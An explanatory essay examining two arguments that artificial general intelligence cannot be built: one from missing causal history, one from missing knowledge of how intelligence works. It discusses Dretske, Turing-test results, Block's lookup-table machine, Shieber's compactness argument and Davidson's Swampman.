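# Two arguments that artificial general intelligence cannot be built: missing causal history and missing knowledge of how intelligence works

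## The two objections and the ideas they rest on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Some people think that nobody can build AGI, or that nobody can build it yet, and two of their arguments are the causal-history objection and the design-knowledge objection. The first is that intelligent behaviour is not genuine intelligence unless the behaviour, or the states behind it, came about in the right way. The second is that nobody can build AGI before understanding how intelligence works.

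The philosopher Fred Dretske (1994) touched on both in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, which is about what it takes to understand a mind. He thought that to understand a thing, you need a recipe for assembling it out of parts you already understand, and that the parts must not already have the feature you are trying to explain. For example, you can't learn what candy is from a recipe that lists candy as an ingredient.

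Dretske began qualifying his title almost at once. A person can understand a device but lack the money or materials to build one. A person can also build a device without understanding it, as Dretske's son did when he assembled a television set from a kit by following the manual and still had no idea how television works. Dretske therefore holds that knowing how a thing is put together is necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient.

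Dretske's title means that anyone who understands a thing knows how to make one. The design-knowledge objection depends on the converse, that anyone who makes a thing must understand it. Neither claim follows from the other, so people who quote the title against AGI are confusing it with its converse. The television kit is a counterexample to the converse as it stands.

Another of Dretske's examples parallels the causal-history objection. In a passage reprinted in *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he wrote that a Rembrandt or a $100 bill made in your basement may pass as authentic, "but it will not be the real thing". Even if the paint or paper is faultless, the forgery lacks the right maker. Dretske used the example only to explain why some people who know a recipe still cannot use it. The causal-history objection is the further claim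 that minds, like banknotes, need the right origin, and he did not make that claim there.

### The argument from missing knowledge

In numbered form, the design-knowledge objection is short:

1. Nobody yet understands how intelligence works.
2. People can build a thing only if they, or those whose design they follow, understand how it works.
3. So nobody can yet build an artificial general intelligence.

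Few people dispute premise 1. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* states that we do not know what thought or intelligence essentially is. The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Its middle clause rules out the television kit as a counterexample, because the son did not understand television but the engineers who designed the kit presumably did. A counterexample therefore has to be a device that works even though nobody understood it when it was built.

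In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted the word "machine" to cover a device that works but whose constructors cannot satisfactorily describe its operation, "because they have applied a method which is largely experimental". He was deciding which machines to admit to the discussion, and his decision does not show that anyone could build a thinking machine that way. But the quoted phrase fairly describes how engineers now build AI systems.

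They use neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training automatically adjusts those weights to reduce the network's errors. The smallest possible network has one weight, which it multiplies by its input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer (the target) is 6, and the weight starts at 1. The output is 2, which is 4 too low. The training program calculates how steeply the squared error changes with the weight. That slope is 2 × (output − target) × input, here 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. A negative slope means that a slightly larger weight would give a smaller error, so the program raises the weight by a small fraction of 16. If the fraction is 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The program then repeats the process with the new weight.

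| Step | Weight | Output | Shortfall from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.864 |

Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so the weight approaches 3. The programmer supplied an example and a rule for adjusting the weight, but did not specify the value 3.

A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, learns from text in much the same way. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program nudges all the weights to make the word that came next a little more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the program adjusts the weights to raise a score that measures how good the outputs are. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas,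 a vice president at Google, considers next-word prediction a special kind of narrow task, because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as of grammar.

Whether the engineers understand what they have made depends on what they are asked to explain. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) holds that language models have a known operating principle, the statistical optimisation of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Vannacci also grants that the models' complexity makes it difficult to retrace the steps behind an output. A working principle, in the sense of an account of why the finished network does what it does, requires more than knowing the training rule. If knowing the training rule is enough, premise 2 is much easier to satisfy and much less of an obstacle to AGI.

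### The argument from missing history

The causal-history objection runs as follows:

1. A thing is intelligent only if its behaviour, or the inner states behind it, came about in the right way.
2. The behaviour and inner states of artificial systems do not come about in that way.
3. So no artificial system is intelligent, whatever it does.

This argument depends mainly on premise 1. Premise 2 is hard to assess until someone says what the right way is. No computer qualifies if the right way is biological evolution, but a trained network might if it is learning from the consequences of one's errors.

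The comparison with banknotes gives little support to premise 1, because many things are what they are regardless of who made them. Vitamin C made by a chemist, for example, is still vitamin C. A more serious argument for premise 1 comes from the theory of meaning. Philosophers use "content" for what a thought, a word or an inner state is about. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) illustrate the idea by contrasting a belief about icebergs with an iceberg, which is not about anything. Intelligence seems to require states with content, because reasoning about icebergs requires having icebergs in mind.

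Some things have only derived meaning, which they get from minds. On the usual view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a sound is a word only if a speaker or a community of speakers has given it a meaning, and signposts and pictures likewise depend on the minds that produce them. Not all meaning can be derived, or there would be no source to derive it from, so human thoughts presumably have original meaning, which they have in their own right.

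A critic can then argue that a computer's output is like the signpost. People wrote the text the machine was trained on and people read its output, but the processing in between may involve no meaning at all. Dretske's rule about candy strengthens the argument, because he barred other people's interpretations from any recipe for thought. Using them, he thought, would be making "one person's candy out of another person's candy".

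According to one family of theories, which includes Dretske's, a state gets its original meaning from its past. The state is about whatever it was selected, or learned, to respond to. If a theory of this kind is true, it supports premise 1, at least for the part of intelligence that consists in having thoughts about things.

Even so, the objection alone does not rule out any behaviour. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality IV* illustrates this with an analogy of Dretske's. A vending machine responds to a coin's size, weight and material. The coin's value, which comes from its place in an economy, does not affect the mechanism, so a slug with the same physical properties will buy the same drink. Likewise, whatever their pasts, two systems in the same physical state and the same surroundings will behave alike or, if the world is not deterministic, have the same chances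 of behaving in each way. A machine with the wrong history might therefore prove theorems or run a company, and premises 1 and 2 give no reason to think it couldn't.

### What each argument would show

People who say AGI is impossible may mean that no machine will ever do the full range of human intellectual work. They may mean that a machine doing all of it would still not be intelligent. Or they may mean only that nobody can build such a machine yet.

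The causal-history objection supports only the claim that the machine would not be intelligent. In the traditional vocabulary, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out, the objection is compatible with weak AI, the existence or prospect of machines that act intelligently. It is aimed at strong AI, the thesis that such actions can be real intelligence. The design-knowledge objection supports the claim that artificial general intelligence cannot be built yet. The claim that it can never be built needs a separate argument that people will never acquire the missing knowledge, or never acquire it in a usable form.

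The claims also differ in what evidence would refute them. A machine that did all the work would refute "never" and "not yet", but it would not affect the claim about real intelligence.

Whether that last claim is about AGI depends on which of several definitions is used. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) traces the term to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 article on military technology that almost nobody noticed. The researcher Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested it independently a few years afterwards, when a group of colleagues wanted a title for a book about machines with general abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) summarises that definition as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work and need not be conscious or think like a human.

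*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, such as working memory and on-the-spot reasoning, each worth 10% of a total score. By the paper's count, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, the 2025 model, scored 57%, and both scored zero for long-term memory storage. A system might meet the economic standard by doing most paid work but miss the psychological one by failing a memory test that any adult would pass.

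Both are standards of performance, however, and a machine can meet them without the causal history the objection requires. The objection applies to AGI only if the definition includes really thinking. Some people do define AGI that way. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now use the term to mean either superhuman intelligence or something like having a soul or being conscious.

This looseness affects public claims about AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

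### The Turing test and the inference from behaviour

The best-known candidate is Turing's. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to investigate and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties and has to tell which is which. In the usual version today, one is a person and the other a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, but machines had not reached that level by then.

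This has since happened. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With that instruction, GPT-4.5 was taken for the human in 73% of its games, so interrogators facing it were right only 27% of the time. Without the instruction, it was taken for the human in 36% of its games, compared with 23% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

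It is doubtful that this reveals much intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. A machine could pass by being charming even if it couldn't do most people's jobs, or fail because of an odd manner even if it were brilliant.

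A better test of behaviour would not settle the dispute, though, because the dispute is partly over what any behaviour can prove. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, they wrote, without looking inside their heads, and we should treat machines the same way. In a letter replying to them, Vannacci wrote that the known mechanism of language models already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence as well. On this view, AGI remains possible in principle, but showing that a machine had it would take behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. That is a strange standard to combine with the design-knowledge objection, because if builders must fully understand a machine before they can build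 it, no machine they build could qualify.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, treated a system's origins as evidence of whether it is intelligent. We have good reason to think that other people produce their answers roughly as we produce ours, but no such reason to think this of a computer built by engineers. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, since it had presumably evolved. This is weaker than premise 1 of the causal-history objection, because evidence about what goes on inside the machine can outweigh evidence about its origins, whereas a forged banknote stays forged however closely one examines it. Maudlin separately argued that behaviour alone could never be enough, because a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence.

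## A machine whose every answer was stored in advance

The idea of the look-up table in Maudlin's comment goes back at least to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, pioneers of information theory and of AI, remarked that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would meet Turing's standard without doing what people ordinarily call thinking. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, credits them with the first sketch of the argument. The philosopher Ned Block worked it out fully in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

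Many people now call Block's imaginary machine Blockhead. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), philosophers generally agree that it would not be intelligent. If they are right, a machine can behave intelligently yet lack intelligence because of how it produces the behaviour. That sounds much like premise 1 of the causal-history objection, so it matters exactly why Blockhead would not be intelligent.

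### The string-searching machine

Block first built the best behavioural definition of intelligence he could, so that nobody could blame his result on a badly designed test. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He dropped Turing's human judge because judges are unreliable. ELIZA was about two hundred lines of code that picked out keywords and turned them into questions, yet its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block replaced the judge with a definition of a "sensible" reply. He thought it very doubtful that anyone could write such a definition without circularity, but he was willing to assume it.

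He also treated intelligence as a capacity rather than a tendency. A paralysed person doesn't reply to questions, and an intelligent person may pretend to be stupid, but the first could reply sensibly if not paralysed, and the second if willing. He therefore defined conversational intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks.

Block's machine fits this definition. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In some of them, everything one party types is sensible in context. Block imagined a large, clever and well-funded team of programmers listing all these sensible conversations and recording them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what a particular person would say, such as Block's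 Aunt Bertha.

The interrogator types a remark, A. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. The machine never works out what a sentence means, because the programmers have already done so.

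The machine has a sensible reply stored for anything the interrogator might type, so it has the capacity that the definition requires. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and wrote that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers". He concluded that the definition is false and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

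The argument also applies to physical behavior. Block imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures of a given size is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list the sequences and store a movement for each. A robot built this way could do everything a person can do, including all intellectual work, by looking up its next move. It would be an AGI by a performance standard, but Block would still deny that it was intelligent.

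He claimed only that at least one kind of processing, the kind in the string-searching machine, cannot produce intelligent behaviour. He didn't think a machine has to work as people do to be intelligent. If Martians talked, traded and wrote for our journals as well as we do, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent merely because psychologists found that their minds worked differently. He admitted that he could not say much about what the string-searching machine lacked, beyond a certain "richness" that might have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving.

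Some philosophers doubt even Block's verdict that the machine is not intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that the machine does process information, though very inefficiently, and that this and its behaviour together might justify crediting it with some intelligence. Most people share Block's intuition, but he had no theory of intelligence to derive his verdict from.

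### The size of the list

Block himself raised the objection that the list would be impossibly long. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. If each of the 100 can be any of the 10¹⁵, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

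The programmers could save much space by storing a single reply to each remark instead of every sensible one. Block also described this version, as a branching tree, but did not calculate its size. On his figures, the tree would have 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, because only the interrogator's 50 sentences would multiply the possibilities. He also suggested restricting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words, but Yudkowsky (2008) calculated in *GAZP vs. GLUT* that even twenty remarks of ten words each would then require 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries.

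Shieber estimated that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. On Block's figures, the number of possible conversations reaches 10¹²⁰ after eight sentences.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. If someone defines gold as yellow metal, you can refute the definition by describing another yellow metal, whether or not any exists. Block added, half playfully, that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head, with creatures the size of electrons to do the recording. He also suggested that a smaller set of stored conversations plus ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. But McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objected that nobody has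 shown how to shrink the table significantly with mere tricks. He thought shrinking it that much would require serious AI research.

The defence from logical possibility works, but it limits what the argument can show about which machines people can build, or whether a machine they have built is intelligent. No actual machine can be a string-searcher with an hour's worth of replies, so an actual machine that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if physics rules out the table, there could be other ways of merely simulating intelligence. But anyone who suspects this of a particular machine needs evidence about that machine, which Block's argument does not provide.

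The table supports the case for AI, at least as far as what machines can do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses it to show that no theorem about what computers can compute prevents them from conversing like people, because a finite table would be enough and a computer can follow one. Any obstacle must be one of resources. Perhaps every program that could converse like a person would need time or memory that grew exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's size does. Nobody has given compelling evidence for this, and it is false if the brain is itself an efficient computer, as many AI researchers believe.

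### Present processing and past origin

To support his verdict, Block told a story, which a colleague assured him was true, about a chess player named Jones. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's moves against the second, and the second's replies against the first. Both games are brilliant, but Jones, who found the method in a comic book, has shown no talent for chess. Block argued that a performance that merely echoes someone else's intelligence is poor evidence of the performer's own. He wrote that no purely behavioural definition can distinguish echoed intelligence from the performer's own, and that "only a partly etiological notion of intelligent behavior will do the trick".

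An etiological notion refers to causes. The causes of a system's reply include both the processing between question and answer and whatever gave the system its internal structure. A chess computer's move, for instance, results from the calculation it has just done and from the work of the engineers who built it years earlier. Someone who says that intelligence depends on how behaviour was produced might mean either the present processing or the system's origin.

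Anyone who watched Jones walk from board to board would see what was wrong with his present processing, without knowing anything about his past. The string-searching machine is a less clear case, because its processing is simple and it also originated in other people's cleverness. To find out which of these makes it unintelligent, we have to change one and keep the other fixed.

In a footnote, Block himself asked the reader to suppose that a cosmic accident had produced the same machine, with the same tapes. This machine has no programmers, so its replies don't reflect anybody's intelligence. He held that it would be "just as unintelligent", because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. Later in the paper, he remarked that it was logically possible for the strings to come into existence by themselves.

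Block made the opposite change when he considered the objection that his argument would apply to any machine, since its intelligence could always be credited to its programmers. He disagreed, writing that if people ever make an intelligent machine, they will presumably do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems. The intelligence would then be the machine's own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even though it is largely the work of their parents. The string-searching machine is different because somebody has already thought of each reply. If it makes a clever pun, the programmers can say which of them came up with it.

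| Machine | How it produces a reply | Where it came from | Block's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String-searching machine | Looks it up | Programmers who wrote every reply | Not intelligent |
| The same machine, made by accident | Looks it up | Chance | Not intelligent |
| Machine that learns and solves problems | Works it out | Engineers | Could be intelligent in its own right |

The verdict changes when the processing changes, but not when only the origin does. Block therefore needs the first reading of "etiological", despite his remark about the programmers. He did not discuss a fourth machine with rich processing and an accidental origin, which would resemble Donald Davidson's Swampman.

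Block's argument doesn't support the general claim that machines only borrow the intelligence of the people who made them. He explicitly rejected that claim, and McDermott calls it a fallacy. A game-playing program may find a forced win that its programmer could never have analysed deeply enough to see, so the program can't have copied the win from the programmer's thinking.

Block's argument also doesn't show that a machine needs the right past. It supports premise 1 of the causal-history objection only if "came about in the right way" refers to what goes on inside the machine as it answers. Premise 2 then becomes a claim about how particular machines work, which people can check by examining them. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, recommends studying the internal workings of language models to find out how they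 produce their answers. Researchers at Microsoft had given GPT-4 a wide range of unfamiliar tasks and concluded from its answers that it might be an early, incomplete AGI. Grzankowski compares GPT-4 with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Investigators found that Hans was picking up unintended cues from the people around him, and that he failed when nobody present knew the answer. Since that paper appeared, researchers have begun to measure how much trained networks store and how much they compute.

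### Compactness as a condition of intelligence

Some people accept that the table is unintelligent but think a small change to the definition will exclude it. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the job of intelligence is to prevent an "exponential explosion of search", in which each further step of a task multiplies the resources it needs. If each step multiplies them by ten, for example, twenty steps multiply them by 10²⁰. Intelligence might then be defined as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett urged Block to make this change at a conference in 1978.

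Block replied that the amended definition places a condition on what goes on inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. He also found it ambiguous. If an intelligent system has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because our own minds may use methods that would lead to such growth on long enough tasks. If it only has to postpone the growth for long enough, some version of the string-searching machine may qualify. Finally, he thought the amendment ad hoc, because it excludes one counterexample but leaves room for others.

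Shieber thought he could meet the last complaint. People object to the machine because it has memorised its answers, which it can do only by using storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Forbidding that much storage is a precise way of forbidding memorisation. He therefore proposed that an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without exponential storage. This "compact conception" refers to the inside of the machine, but he argued that an ordinary Turing test can reveal whether a machine satisfies it, because no machine is larger than the universe.

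To be safe, he raised his estimate of the universe's capacity from 10¹²⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table has to cover every possible conversation, and each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possibilities. A table of 10²⁰⁰ bits could therefore cover conversations of at most about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ bits, or roughly 670. English carries about one bit per letter, so this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

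A machine might still pass one short test by luck, so Shieber proposed repeating the test with randomly chosen remarks. By his formula, a machine that could reply sensibly in less than half of all possible conversations would have about one chance in 10²⁷ of doing so in three-quarters of 1,000 random ones. Shieber agreed that Block was right about what is logically possible, but argued that the difference between that and his own statistical conclusion was too small to matter in practice.

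A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), accounts for the time signals need to travel, since a table the size of the universe could not supply an answer in time if it were stored billions of light years away. Even if every smallest meaningful volume of space could store a bit, the longest test a memorising machine could pass would last about 27 seconds. A stricter limit from quantum gravity reduces this to about 18 seconds. A machine a mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could only pass a test of less than six seconds.

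The same reasoning applies to real language models. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bits each, take up about 6.5 trillion bits. By Shieber's formula, a pure lookup table of that size would run out of replies after about 43 bits of conversation, or nine words. Llama can converse for longer than that, so it isn't Blockhead, though it may have other faults.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from a research fellowship on the theory of agents, gives a test that can rule out a lookup table for any program whose length is known. Suppose the program correctly answers n different questions, all with different answers. A table would need 2n entries, one for each question and one for each answer. Each entry takes at least log₂(2n) bits to distinguish it from the others, so the table takes at least 2n × log₂(2n) bits. For 1,000 questions, this is about 22,000 bits. A shorter program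 that gets all 1,000 right cannot be storing the answers in such a table.

A machine might instead use a smaller table as part of a calculation. For example, a program that squares the last digit of a whole number could work out the digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. The post's author counts this as really computing the answer, because the program has captured something about the problem that lets it handle new numbers. One commenter replied that almost all real programs are mixtures of this sort, and that asking which method a program uses is usually more useful than asking whether it contains a table.

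Others have built compactness into the measurement of intelligence. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a proposal by David Dowe that a machine taking the Turing test should also be required to have a compressed representation of the subject. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) scores a table by dividing the base-2 logarithm of its number of entries by its total size in bits. A table of 1,024 entries of 10 bits each scores 10/10,240, or about 0.001. Doubling the number of entries roughly halves the score, so a table large enough for conversation scores practically zero. This agrees with Block's verdict but doesn't independently support it, because the formula penalises storage by definition.

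A program isn't necessarily intelligent just because it is too compact to be a table. Block described a computer that starts with the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates how your typing fingers will move in response to the words on your screen. It would reply exactly as you would, and it would need no more equipment to run for a year than for an hour. Block thought that even when you would be doing philosophy, the computer would only be calculating the paths of particles. He admitted that his case for this was incomplete, and many people who think that minds are a kind of computation would reject it, especially for a computer that simulated your psychology and not just your particles. The compactness reply is very strong against tables, but it doesn't settle this disagreement.

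### Intelligence in the making of the table

Yudkowsky asked where the table came from. He was writing about consciousness, but much of his argument also applies to intelligence. Almost every possible table of that size contains gibberish, so one that gives humanlike answers is extremely improbable, and its existence needs an explanation. The obvious explanation is that someone took a complete description of a human brain and calculated its response to every possible input. In that case the table resembles a mobile phone, which produces philosophical remarks because a philosopher is speaking at the other end. If someone instead generated tables at random and picked one that gave sensible answers, whatever selected it must have been able to recognise sensible answers.

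This reply places the intelligence behind the table's answers outside the table, which is consistent with Block's view that it belongs to the programmers. Yudkowsky also considered a table drawn from the bin by pure chance. He thought it would not be conscious, since consciousness must involve more than inputs and outputs. That matches Block's footnote about the cosmic accident.

McDermott thought that the table's origin caused more trouble for Block. If an actor played Aunt Bertha live over a wire, nobody would say that a machine had passed the test. If a crowd of actors instead recorded answers to every possible next remark, and the machine played back the one it needed, the interrogator would still be talking to actors, with a short delay. If the actors worked two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually a whole hour ahead, the result would be Block's machine. McDermott could find no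 point at which the interrogator stops talking to the actors, so he would disqualify the machine as a contestant. Block had compared his machine to a two-way radio, but he noted that the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, while his programmers never do.

The table could also come about without any actors. McDermott imagined a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. Programmers often speed up a program with an optimising compiler, another program that does some of the work in advance. Here the compiler would replace the instruction "read the remark and work out a reply" with a separate branch for each possible remark, and fill in the reply that the model would give. Then it would do the same for the second remark on every branch, and so on for the hour. At the end, the model's store of beliefs would be gone and only the table would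 be left. Each step is mechanical and preserves the program's behaviour. McDermott saw no plausible step at which the intelligence would vanish, so he concluded that the table might be intelligent.

But to fill in the replies, the compiler has to carry out the model's reasoning for every possible conversation. The finished table does none of that reasoning again when someone talks to it. McDermott's step-by-step argument therefore leaves two possible reasons to call the table intelligent. If the reason is that it descends from an intelligent program, then history matters, and an artificial system can have the right history. If the reason is what it can do now, then an identical table made by accident is intelligent too, and Block's original verdict was wrong.

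## Thinkers without a past and machines without a learning history

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson described the case that Block had left out, a copy of a person made by accident. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and goes on writing philosophy articles, and nobody notices any difference.

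Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and he can't remember the house. When he says "house", he doesn't mean a house, because he never learned the word in a setting that would give it that meaning. Davidson added that he could not see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds, or have any thoughts.

The claims about recognising and remembering are easy to accept, since nobody can remember a house they have never come across. The claim that Swampman has no thoughts is much stronger. Davidson based it on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is a different substance. A person on Earth and her physical double on the other planet both say "water", but each means the liquid she learned the word from. So two people can be in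 the same physical state and mean different things. *Why 'Swampman' Would Not Even Get as Far as Thinking It Was Davidson* quotes a passage in which Davidson compared this to sunburn. Two people may have identical red skin, but only the one who got it from the sun is sunburned.

Putnam's doubles both mean something by their words, however, so Davidson needed a further step to conclude that Swampman means nothing. He limited this conclusion in a footnote, saying he was not suggesting that an object made by accident or by engineers could never think. Swampman "simply needs time" to build a history of dealings with the things he talks about.

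The philosophers Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig found the case hard to reconcile with the rest of Davidson's philosophy. Davidson held that an interpreter with no prior knowledge of a language can work out what its speakers mean by matching the sentences they accept with the circumstances that prompt them. This method would work on Swampman, because it relies on how a speaker responds now. *Why 'Swampman' Would Not Even Get as Far as Thinking It Was Davidson* reports Lepore and Ludwig's conclusion that requiring a history would undercut Davidson's claim that the interpreter's standpoint is basic. This is a serious problem for Davidson, but other philosophers have derived the same requirement from theories that don't depend on interpreters.

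### Davidson on the Turing test

Davidson (1990), in *Turing's Test*, applied the idea to computers. He granted that if an object answers questions sensibly in English, this can hardly be an accident. Somebody's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible, but it may not be the object's. A programmer may have known what the words stood for and given the machine only the connections between words. In that case the machine doesn't mean anything by the words on the screen, even though they have a meaning.

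An interrogator who sees only the words can't tell whether this is so. Davidson objected that the test keeps the interrogator from seeing how the machine's words relate to things in the world, not that it ignores the machine's insides. He wanted the interrogator to be able to observe the machine, with both responding to the same objects and to each other.

Davidson argued that even using a word on the right occasions is not enough to mean something by it. A computer with a camera might be programmed to say "That's a dog" whenever a dog came into range. Davidson compared it with a person who learned the word "dog" from cogs, imaginary animals that look exactly like dogs. This person now says "dog" on the same occasions as everyone else but means cog, so using the word for a dog is a mistake. A computer that has never encountered a dog can't mean dog either, and Davidson saw no reason to think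 it means anything. "Thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort," he wrote, though he admitted that it was unclear exactly what sort.

In a companion paper, *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson asked which features a person could lose and still be able to think. Since people are physical objects, he saw no reason why engineers could not build something that thinks, so a thinker need not have been born. It need not be made of flesh either, because silicon or "reconstituted orange juice" would do if it could perform in the same way. But he held that a built object could have thoughts only if it had learned from interacting with the world.

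Davidson thus distinguished an object's origin from its later history. The forged Rembrandt in Dretske's example has the wrong origin, and nothing that happens to it later can change that. But on Davidson's view, a machine with the wrong history can acquire a better one.

He had other doubts about the computers of his day. A computer could give the time of a flight to London without knowing what a flight is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. A chess computer had no general idea of winning. But these doubts were about how little the machines could do, so they might not apply to a machine with a much wider range of abilities.

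Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agreed that a machine that came together in a sandstorm could not think about Socrates or water, because nothing would connect it to either. But he thought this was true of only some concepts. To have the concept of a leg, you need to know what legs do, and an exact copy of your brain would know that as well as you do, even if it had always been in a vat. The copy would also be as good at mathematics as you are.

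Kuczynski used a cat, Toonces, and a dog, Fido, to explain the difference. Only someone with the right connection to the two animals can think that Toonces is chasing Fido. But the thought that some creature with pointy ears is chasing some creature with floppy ears doesn't involve either animal in particular. If thoughts of this general kind need no causal ties, Swampman can have many of them.

A follower of Davidson would answer that we learned "creature" and "ear" from creatures and ears. Kuczynski doubted that this matters, but he gave no theory of how a concept gets its meaning without causal contact with the things it is about. His case is stronger for mathematics. People can think about the number seven although numbers don't cause anything, so at least some concepts can't depend on such contact.

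### How learning could give a state its meaning

Davidson said that meaning requires a history, but he didn't explain in detail how past events could give a present state its meaning. Dretske tried to explain this. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes how Dretske started from the way one thing can indicate another. The ring of a working doorbell indicates that someone is pressing the button, but a ring caused by a short circuit doesn't. Indication in this sense can't be false, because there is no indication when the connection fails. A theory of thought therefore needs something more, since thoughts can be false.

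Dretske added the idea of a function. The doorbell is supposed to indicate that someone is at the door, so we can say it rang falsely when nobody is there. But people gave the doorbell this function, and Dretske had a rule against explaining thought by other people's thoughts. So he needed a function that nobody had assigned, and he thought learning could supply one.

Suppose a young insect-eating bird lives in a wood where some beetles have orange stripes and taste bitter. A state of the bird's visual system, B, switches on when a striped beetle is in view. At first, B has no special effect on the bird's behavior. The bird eats a striped beetle, finds it bitter and spits it out. After this has happened a few times, the bird's brain has changed, and B now makes the bird turn away.

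Learning connected B, rather than some other state, to turning away because B was on when a bitter beetle was there. So what B indicated partly explains why it now controls the bird's behaviour. In Dretske's terms, B has acquired the function of indicating bitter beetles, and that is its content. B can now be wrong, because if a harmless beetle with the same stripes comes along, B switches on and misrepresents it as bitter, and the bird turns away.

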